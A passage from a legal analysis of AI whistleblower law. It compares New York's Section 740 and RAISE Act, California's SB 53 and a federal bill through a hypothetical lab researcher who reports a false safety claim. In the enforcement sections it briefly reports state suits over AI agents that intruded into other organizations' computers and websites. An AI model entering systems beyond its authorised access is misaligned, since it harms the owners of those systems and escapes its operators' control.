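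In that lawsuit, the employee must first show that the protected report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely true than not." Under this rule, a vice president's testimony that she had planned the Manhattan developer's reorganization before March 1 would probably not be enough without documents from that time.

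Greenberg Traurig lists the remedies as injunctions, attorneys' fees and damages for any harm suffered. An injunction stays in force while the developer appeals, so an employee who gets their job back could keep working while the case continues. A developer must also tell its employees, including new hires and remote staff, about these rights and have them acknowledge a written notice every year.

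### How the final text narrowed SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. A California Legislature analysis from that month summarizes a version of the bill that protected any "employee" and listed false or misleading statements about a developer's management of critical risk as a separate subject for reports. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

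The change in who can report probably matters more than the change in what they can report. The enacted text still covers reports of false statements about catastrophic risk, because such statements violate SB 53's rules for developers. But it protects only people with responsibility for safety, which excludes many who could notice a problem. A software engineer might see that the company switched off a safeguard to save money, or a member of the communications team might receive two incompatible accounts of the same test.

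Employees not covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections still have California's general whistleblower statute, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls Section 1102.5 the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies. It protects employees who report violations of any law or regulation, whether to the government or within the company. An engineer who reports that a company's transparency report is false, in violation of SB 53, can therefore use Section 1102.5.

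However, the institute considers the main gap in Section 1102.5 to be its lack of protection for someone who reports a serious risk to public safety when no law has been violated. If the company had described the result honestly and followed its framework, the statute would not protect the engineer for reporting that a model gives useful help with a pathogen. A colleague on the safety team could report the same facts under SB 53. Calling the protections an illusion is therefore too strong, but SB 53's narrower definition of a covered employee leaves most of a developer's staff without protection when they warn about dangers that break no law.

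### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would apply nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties on May 15, 2025, and members of the House soon introduced a companion bill. More than 20 public interest organizations urged Congress to pass it in a June 10 letter, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

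The Institute for Law & AI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. It also mentions an open letter in which AI company employees demanded a "right to warn" the public about serious risks. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated.

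The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that they could report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a lapse that could let a foreign entity steal the technology, or an "AI violation". AI violations include breaches of federal laws on the development and use of AI. They also include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose, which addresses part of the open letter's complaint. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was such a vulnerability or violation.

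The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover every report that Section 740 covers. The RAISE Act is a state law, so the Manhattan researcher would have to connect the false passage to a federal law, such as the ban on deceptive business practices, or to a danger that the company had ignored. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* also lists different recipients: most federal regulatory and law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, Congress, supervisors and company compliance programs. The researcher's message to her manager could qualify, but her complaint to New York's Attorney General probably would not, because "the attorney general" in a federal bill means the US attorney general.

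A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor and could then go to federal court. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for damages. If the researcher won in February 2029 after losing $300,000 in salary, double back pay would be $600,000. Legal 500 gives the time limit as six years, compared with two under Section 740.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill borrows its complaint procedure from the federal aviation whistleblower statute. Under that statute, a worker must show that the report contributed to the retaliation, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The bill's burden of proof would therefore resemble the one in California's law.

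Congress could also limit forced arbitration of AI workers' whistleblower claims, which New York cannot easily do, by making an exception to the Federal Arbitration Act. It made one for whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which employers cannot force into arbitration through an agreement signed before the dispute. A similar exception would let AI workers' cases reach public courts, where judges could settle what counts as a reasonable belief that a model is dangerous.

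In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500, so it does not yet give anyone any rights. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

### The terms side by side

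The table compares Section 740 with the three AI-specific texts. Only Section 740 and SB 53 are law.

| | Section 740 | Dropped New York clause | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors working on critical harm | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies |
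| Subject | Any violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm | Violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Violation of federal AI-related law, failure to respond to a specific danger, or security vulnerability |
| Prior notice to employer | Good-faith effort before going to a public body, with five exceptions | None | None | None |
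| Recipients | Supervisors and public bodies | The developer and New York's Attorney General | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors and compliance programs |
| Proof of retaliation | Unsettled | Not specified | Report contributed; employer must then meet a high standard | Probably the same as SB 53 |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, front pay, punitive damages, legal costs | Injunction, and up to $10,000 per violation | Damages, injunction, legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

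### The researcher and her San Francisco colleague

Suppose the colleague in San Francisco also evaluates biological risks and finds the same false passage. On March 1, 2027, each reports it to her state's Attorney General without telling a manager, and the company fires both for doing so. The Manhattan researcher has probably lost her Section 740 claim because she skipped the required notice. Her colleague still has a claim under SB 53, which requires a similar transparency report and does not require her to notify the company first.

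If both tell their managers first, the colleague's advantage is smaller. Her burden of proof is settled and favorable, while the researcher has to argue about which test applies. Their remedies are harder to rank. Section 740 expressly provides for front pay and punitive damages. The California law refers broadly to damages, which may include compensation for emotional distress, a remedy Section 740 does not list.

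New York law may protect workers outside the safety team better than California law does. An engineer in Manhattan can report a substantial and specific danger under Section 740 even if the company has broken no law, while an engineer in San Francisco is generally protected only for reporting a violation. Freelancers also have an advantage in New York because Section 740 expressly covers individual contractors, while SB 53 refers to employees. A virologist hired for three weeks to write test questions would first have to show that she counts as an employee under California law.

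SB 53 may not protect the colleague's complaint if she sends it only to New York's Attorney General. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, Section 1102.5 protects reports to "the government," which could include an official in another state, but she can avoid the question by sending the same information to California's Attorney General. Both California statutes would cover her complaint to a manager.

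The Manhattan researcher might also be able to use California law. She fits SB 53's definition of a covered employee, and her March 1 message went to someone with authority over her. But she works in New York, and although SB 53 does not expressly limit where it applies, Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. She would have a better argument if executives in San Francisco decided to dismiss her, since a federal judge allowed the cameraman in the Roc Nation case to use Section 1102.5 for that reason. If the vice president made the decision in New York, a California claim would probably fail.

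When both states' laws apply, an employee can bring claims under both. New York repealed its rule that suing under Section 740 waived other rights, and SB 53 provides its remedies in addition to those under other laws. The employee can't collect the same lost salary twice, but one claim may survive if the other fails. If a jury found that the Manhattan researcher had given the company too little time to correct the report, that finding would not defeat a valid California claim. Employees of listed companies may have a third claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if their report also concerns securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government.

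### Whether New York needs its own AI clause

Since 2022, Section 740 has protected employees who report substantial and specific dangers, even when no law has been violated. Supporters of AI-specific laws often argue that general whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct, but this argument is weaker in New York than in California. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes both SB 53 and the federal bill as meaningful expansions of existing protections. A New York clause that copied only SB 53's list of subjects would add almost nothing to Section 740.

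The better reasons to add a clause are Section 740's notice rule and the workers the section leaves out. Under the notice rule, an employee with accurate information can lose protection by contacting the Attorney General even a day too early. A clause could let AI workers go directly to the Attorney General or the DFS office. It could also protect staff at outside testing firms, who may know better than anyone whether a developer has described their work accurately. It could adopt California's burden of proof as well. The dropped clause would have addressed notice and outside testers, but not the burden of proof.

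The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can neutralize whistleblower statutes through agreements they require employees to sign. A researcher who reads a broad confidentiality agreement is unlikely to know that a New York judge might refuse to enforce it. An express ban on contract terms that block whistleblowing would be easier to understand and would also help employees who never hire a lawyer.

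Companies can reply that the notice rule lets them fix honest mistakes before a regulator gets involved. Direct reporting could also send sensitive biological information to officials before anyone at the company has considered how to share it safely. But SB 53 already allows direct reports about the same developers, so such reports would not be entirely new to them. A clause could also permit direct reports while limiting what employees attach.

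A separate clause also has risks for employees. Lawmakers negotiate AI bills with the companies they regulate, and SB 53 shows how a late change to one definition can exclude most of the workforce. If New York adopted a clause limited to safety staff, an employer might argue that lawmakers had meant to exclude everyone else. The clause would have to preserve Section 740 expressly, as the 2025 version did. According to Cooley, the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could invalidate a clause inside the RAISE Act along with the rest of the act. Section 740 is a less obvious target because it is a general employment statute.

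New York could instead improve Section 740 for everyone. Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, also co-sponsored the April 2025 bill to amend it, according to the New York State Senate. That bill would keep the notice requirement, so it would not solve the main problem. In May 2026, the legislature passed the Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act. Thompson Coburn's *NY State Legislature Passes Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* (2026) explains that the act, if enacted, would void contract terms that waive or limit employees' rights, remedies or claims under the Labor Law. That could help against restrictive confidentiality agreements and clauses that choose another state's law, although the Federal Arbitration Act would probably still protect most arbitration agreements.

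A law can also let officials act against retaliation, so that the employee does not have to finance the case alone. The dropped clause would have allowed New York's Attorney General to sue. In 2024, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul proposed writing into state law his Workplace Rights Bureau's authority to investigate employers that retaliate or threaten to do so, according to WQLZ's *Illinois AG announces legislation to protect workers from retaliatory employers across state* (2024). His proposal covered workers in general, not just those at AI companies.

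A short AI clause would be worth adding if it removed the notice requirement for reports to the state, covered outside testers and left Section 740 intact. Copying SB 53 in full would be a mistake, because its narrow definition of an employee would encourage employers to dispute who works on safety.

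## How the Attorney General can use an employee's report

The evaluation researcher's complaint, filed on March 22, 2027, gives the Attorney General a reason to ask the developer for records. The RAISE Act does not oblige the Attorney General to follow up, and the complaint alone would not be enough to win a penalty. Investigators would still have to establish which version of the model the company tested, which it released, and what the people who wrote the transparency report knew.

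### The September alert and the ASSET Unit

On September 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers, as Gurrieri (2026) reported in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. She offered them a confidential channel and said that developers "have a responsibility to ensure their products are safe", according to Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*. Section 740 may protect an employee who warns of a dangerous but lawful release, but James could usually sue only over a violation of law or a deception.

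The RAISE Act was still more than three months from taking effect. Mondaq reports that James also cited New York's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to secure personal data; the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; and her office's general civil powers. So an employee who knew in October 2026 that a developer's AI agent had entered another company's computers could have given her something to investigate before the RAISE Act took effect.

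Section 740 is not on Mondaq's list. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) also omits it from the laws listed for the new enforcement unit. Someone who read only these summaries would not learn that an employee can lose protection by going to the state before telling a supervisor.

James has tried to enforce Section 740 herself. In 2021 she sued Amazon, alleging that it had punished two Staten Island warehouse workers for complaining about safety during the pandemic. A state appeals court dismissed the case in 2022, partly because it held that federal labor law left the retaliation claims to the National Labor Relations Board. A researcher's complaint about a published report is not obviously a dispute over working conditions, so a court might not dismiss an AI case on that ground. But James sued under a section of New York's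 Executive Law that covers repeated or persistent illegality, and firing one researcher may not qualify.

James announced the ASSET Unit on November 17, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division, works closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and provides technical expertise to other investigations. Legal 500 reports that it appears to be the first state enforcement team in the country to focus solely on AI, and that the office was still hiring attorneys for it in late November.

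The researcher's complaint would therefore reach a very new team. The office knows the RAISE Act well because, according to Mondaq, it helped draft it. But the unit may need outside scientists to decide whether two versions of a model differ enough to make a test result misleading.

### What the state can learn without insiders

Anyone who reads a developer's website can see some violations. An investigator can tell without help that a transparency report is missing or, with a little more effort, that it mentions no outside firm even though the developer's framework promises that one will assess every new model.

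The DFS office, which New York calls DIGIT, also receives confidential incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. It currently asks for the summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the first would normally be due by April 30, 2027. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the office weighs factors such as an incident's severity and any continuing risk when deciding whether to pass these documents to the Attorney General.

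New York is also setting up a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the DFS office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the center found that a released model gave useful help with a pathogen, and the developer had claimed the opposite in its transparency report, the Attorney General would have a lead. But the center's test could not show whether the developer had tested the model months earlier.

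Outsiders also notice some of the harm that AI systems cause. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued or are considering suits over AI agents that entered other organizations' websites. A website's owner can complain about an intrusion, but people outside an AI company are unlikely to notice that it skipped a test.

An independent auditor might notice, but the final RAISE Act does not require an audit. The version that Hochul signed in December 2025 gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text omits that access, so the Attorney General cannot routinely see what a developer redacts.

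Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, may partly make up for the missing audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent safety audits, according to The Paypers. An auditor under that law could find the same mismatch as the Manhattan researcher. New York's Act does not require the developer to send such an audit to New York, so the Attorney General would have to get it from the company or from Illinois.

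Employees can report things that none of these sources would reveal. They may know that the published summary omitted a bad result, that the company classified an incident as a routine bug to avoid reporting it, or that an author received a correction before publication and ignored it. Evidence of an ignored correction is especially useful because the developer's main defense depends on what its staff believed.

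### Screening, interview and preservation

Investigators would first check whether the RAISE Act allows a penalty. The company must be a large frontier developer, which the DFS office's public list should show, and the model must have a connection to New York. The report must also date from 2027, as it does here.

Suppose an investigator interviews the researcher on April 8. The investigator should ask for details that identify the test log, and should also ask what the researcher could not see. If another team had access to the final version, she may not know whether that team ran its own test. Saying so helps the investigation, because the office will then know which other records to request.

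On May 3, after the developer has dismissed the researcher, the office sends the developer a letter demanding that it preserve relevant documents. The office can address the letter to one of the three contacts that each large developer must name in its disclosure statement. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the main contact is responsible for inquiries from government bodies.

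Waiting this long could mean losing evidence. If the company automatically deletes chat messages after 30 days, it has already deleted those from before April 3, including any discussion of the researcher's March 1 complaint. The company may have had a duty to save them earlier if it reasonably expected an investigation, but that would have to be proved in a separate dispute. A letter sent in March would have saved more evidence, although it might also have revealed sooner that someone had gone to the state.

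### The subpoena

The RAISE Act's violations clause authorizes the Attorney General to sue for a penalty but does not mention subpoenas. Her office can rely on Section 63(12) of the Executive Law, the provision James used against Amazon, which allows her to demand documents and testimony when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A false statement in a public document could qualify even if published only once, because the law treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated.

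A company can ask a court to cancel a subpoena, but the standard favors the state. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), New York's Court of Appeals presumed that the Attorney General was acting in good faith and asked whether the material was reasonably related to the matter under investigation. A subpoena based on a complaint that identifies a passage, a log and two versions of a model should easily meet that standard. An anonymous note claiming that a lab "lies about safety" would be a much weaker basis for demanding thousands of internal files.

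The developer could object that the test log contains trade secrets or dangerous biological information. A court would more likely limit who can read the log than let the developer withhold it entirely. The developer can, however, refuse to hand over privileged advice from its lawyers.

### Comparing the records with the published report

Investigators would need several records, because the log on its own shows only what happened in one test:

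| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Test log | Which version the company tested, and when |
| Release record | Which version customers received |
| Training record | What changed between the two versions |
| Framework in force on release day | Whether the company had promised a new test |
| Drafts and comments on the passage | What its authors knew before publication |
| Other teams' evaluation results | Whether someone tested the released version elsewhere |

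Suppose the last of these records contains a second log showing that a team in San Francisco tested the released version two days before launch. Then the passage was true, and the researcher was wrong to think the company had tested only the earlier version. The Attorney General has no case over the passage, but the researcher may still have one under Section 740, because she needed only reasonable grounds for her belief.

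In a second version of the story, the investigators find no other test, but they learn from the training record that the company changed only how the model formats its answers. The passage is still inaccurate, but the company can argue that the inaccuracy was not material because no reader would have judged the biological risk differently.

The state's case is strongest if the later training included thousands of biology papers and the company never tested the resulting model. Readers would have relied on a test of a less knowledgeable model. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the released model is dangerous, since the Act penalizes materially false statements whether or not they lead to harm.

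### The good-faith defense

The Act does not specify who must prove that a false statement falls under the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Courts often place the burden on the party relying on an exception, which here would be the developer.

An author who copied the passage from the previous model's report may have acted in good faith, but the copying is hard to call reasonable if nobody checked the version number. The company would have a better defense if a written comparison from before the launch had concluded that the two versions behaved alike. An email telling the author that "we never ran this on the final build" would probably defeat that defense. The researcher's message of March 1 is less useful on this point because she sent it after publication.

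National Law Review advises developers to preserve their evaluations, approvals and the evidence for their public statements. These records would let a company answer an unfounded complaint quickly, but they would also help the state if the complaint were correct.

In the bill text from the New York State Senate, the good-faith defense applies only to the subdivision on false statements, not to the duty to publish a compliant transparency report or the duty to follow the framework. If the framework promised a new biological assessment before each release, the Attorney General could sue over a missing assessment even if whoever wrote the report made an honest mistake. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

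### Penalties and settlement

The Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, but it does not specify how to count violations. A court could treat what the researcher discovered as one violation, with a maximum of $1 million. The Attorney General could argue that the company made a false statement, published a report that did not comply with the Act, and failed to follow its framework. If a court counted these as a first violation and two subsequent ones, the maximum would be $7 million.

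The developer could answer that "subsequent" means later in time, or even after an earlier court ruling. No court decision settles this. The smallest company that can face these penalties has $500 million in annual revenue, of which $7 million is 1.4 percent and $1 million is 0.2 percent. Either sum would matter little to larger developers, so they may worry more about the publicity and the cost of the investigation.

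The penalty clause also does not mention orders to correct a report or repeat a test. The Attorney General could seek a court order under the Executive Law, but a settlement would be faster. New York law lets her accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop an unlawful practice, instead of suing. The developer might agree to make a payment, correct the passage, test the released model and let an outside expert review its next two reports. Breaking the promise later would count as initial proof that the developer had violated the law.

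Such a settlement might not help the researcher. The Act gives her no share of the payment, and the Attorney General does not represent her in the dispute over her job. An admission that the passage was false would support her claim that her belief was reasonable, but companies often settle without admitting anything. If the case goes to trial, she may have to testify, and the developer's lawyers would question her about her memory, her motives and her own lawsuit.

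### Whether tips will lead to most cases

Mondaq expects James's alert to lead more insiders to complain. Evidence from other fields suggests that such complaints matter, but it does not show what share of RAISE Act cases will start with one.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, and internal audits, the next most common method, uncovered 14 percent. Employees supplied 52 percent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 22 percent of all cases.

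That survey is an imperfect guide to AI enforcement because the employers in it were the victims of fraud and had good reason to act on a tip. In the Manhattan case, the employer is the suspect, and the employee risks her career by reporting it to the state. The survey also covers only discovered frauds. Still, it suggests that employees notice misconduct that routine checks miss, and New York's law doesn't require an outside audit that might catch it.

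Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are a closer comparison, because its whistleblowers report companies to a government agency. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending in September 2024, but two people submitted more than 14,000 of them. It paid awards to 47 people that year. These numbers do not give a success rate, because cases take years and many useful tips earn no award. Still, the ASSET Unit should expect most of the complaints it receives not to lead to a case.

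The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected when the person's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The RAISE Act offers no award, and copying the SEC's terms would not change much. The penalty for a single first violation could never exceed the $1 million threshold. If the Attorney General collected the full $7 million, a 10 percent award would be $700,000, slightly less than the roughly $717,000 in salary and equity that the researcher stands to lose.

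New York does pay whistleblowers under its False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the state's behalf over money a company wrongly took or withheld from it, and keep part of what the state recovers. In 2018, Sprint paid $330 million to settle a sales tax case that began this way, and the whistleblower received $62.7 million. A false transparency report does not normally cost the state money, but the law might apply if a developer used false safety claims to sell its model to a state agency.

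The closest New York precedent may be the Attorney General's 2014 lawsuit against Barclays. The bank ran a private trading venue, known as a dark pool, and told investors that the venue protected them from predatory high-speed traders. According to the complaint, the bank had removed one of the largest such traders from a chart it showed clients. Former employees told investigators how the venue really worked. In early 2016, the bank admitted misleading investors and agreed to pay $70 million, half of it to New York.

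Like a transparency report, Barclays' chart was a technical statement that customers could not check. But the state also had the bank's internal emails and data, and it sued under a securities law that gives the Attorney General unusually broad powers. Barclays' clients had money at stake, and a federal regulator was investigating the same conduct. An AI evaluator's complaint may be the state's only evidence at first, which makes it more important but harder to corroborate.

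Insiders' tips will probably lead to many of the cases about false test results and skipped safety steps. They should matter less for missing documents, late filings and intrusions into other companies' systems, which outsiders can notice. The RAISE Act will have no enforcement record before 2027, and the ASSET Unit may bring only a few cases in its first years, so even if a high percentage of them began with insiders' tips, the number of tips would be very small.

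### How far the source can stay secret

The Attorney General's office can promise to treat a complaint as confidential, but it cannot stop the developer from working out who made it. If investigators ask for one log by name, the developer can list everyone who opened that file. Investigators could hide their interest in the log by asking for every biological assessment of the developer's last three models, but that would take longer and give the developer more reason to object to the subpoena.

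Disclosure under New York's public records law is a smaller risk. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the RAISE Act exempts reports to the DFS office from that law, even after the office passes them to another agency. A complaint that an employee sends directly to the Attorney General depends instead on the law's general exceptions, which let agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them would interfere with an investigation or identify a confidential source. Agencies can also withhold records whose release would invade someone's privacy without good reason.

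A lawsuit makes it harder to keep the researcher's role secret. In *Cirale v. 80 Pine St. Corp.* (1974), which concerned a city investigation of a steam explosion, the Court of Appeals recognized a privilege for confidential communications to public officials when the public interest requires secrecy. A court must weigh that interest against the other side's need for the information. The Attorney General may be able to leave the researcher out of the case if the company's records prove the violation, but she will have to testify under her own name if the state needs her to explain what a colleague said at a meeting.

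An employee who wants to stay anonymous is therefore safest when her complaint leads investigators to documents that need no explanation from her, and when many colleagues had access to them. The researcher can point investigators to such documents, but because she already complained to her manager, her colleagues' access does little to hide her identity.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

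The Attorney General can use the RAISE Act only as long as federal law does not displace it. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation can override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacks that authority.

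None of these measures is a statute, so none repeals the RAISE Act, but they can still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told a Utah state senator it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue, and that the bill died in the state senate.

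Congress could override the RAISE Act directly. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democratic representative introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of New York's law. The word "new" may or may not exempt a state law already in force.

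The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed on November 19 to let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by late November. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Someone would also have to decide which rules are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than a 15-day federal deadline would be, but a federal law with audits and a slower deadline would be harder to compare with New York's.

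Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That makes a complete ban on state AI laws unlikely for now. But 259 is short of the 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member votes, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Congress may pass nothing, so the RAISE Act would stay in place unless a court blocks it. Industry representatives are still asking for a single national approach. The head of one trade group defended that position at a December 1 panel, which Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

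Even the original FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. That should include Section 740 and New York's ban on deceptive business practices. If Congress overrode the RAISE Act in the summer of 2027, the Attorney General might lose her claim for a penalty during the investigation. The researcher should keep her retaliation claim, because when she made her report in March, she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law.
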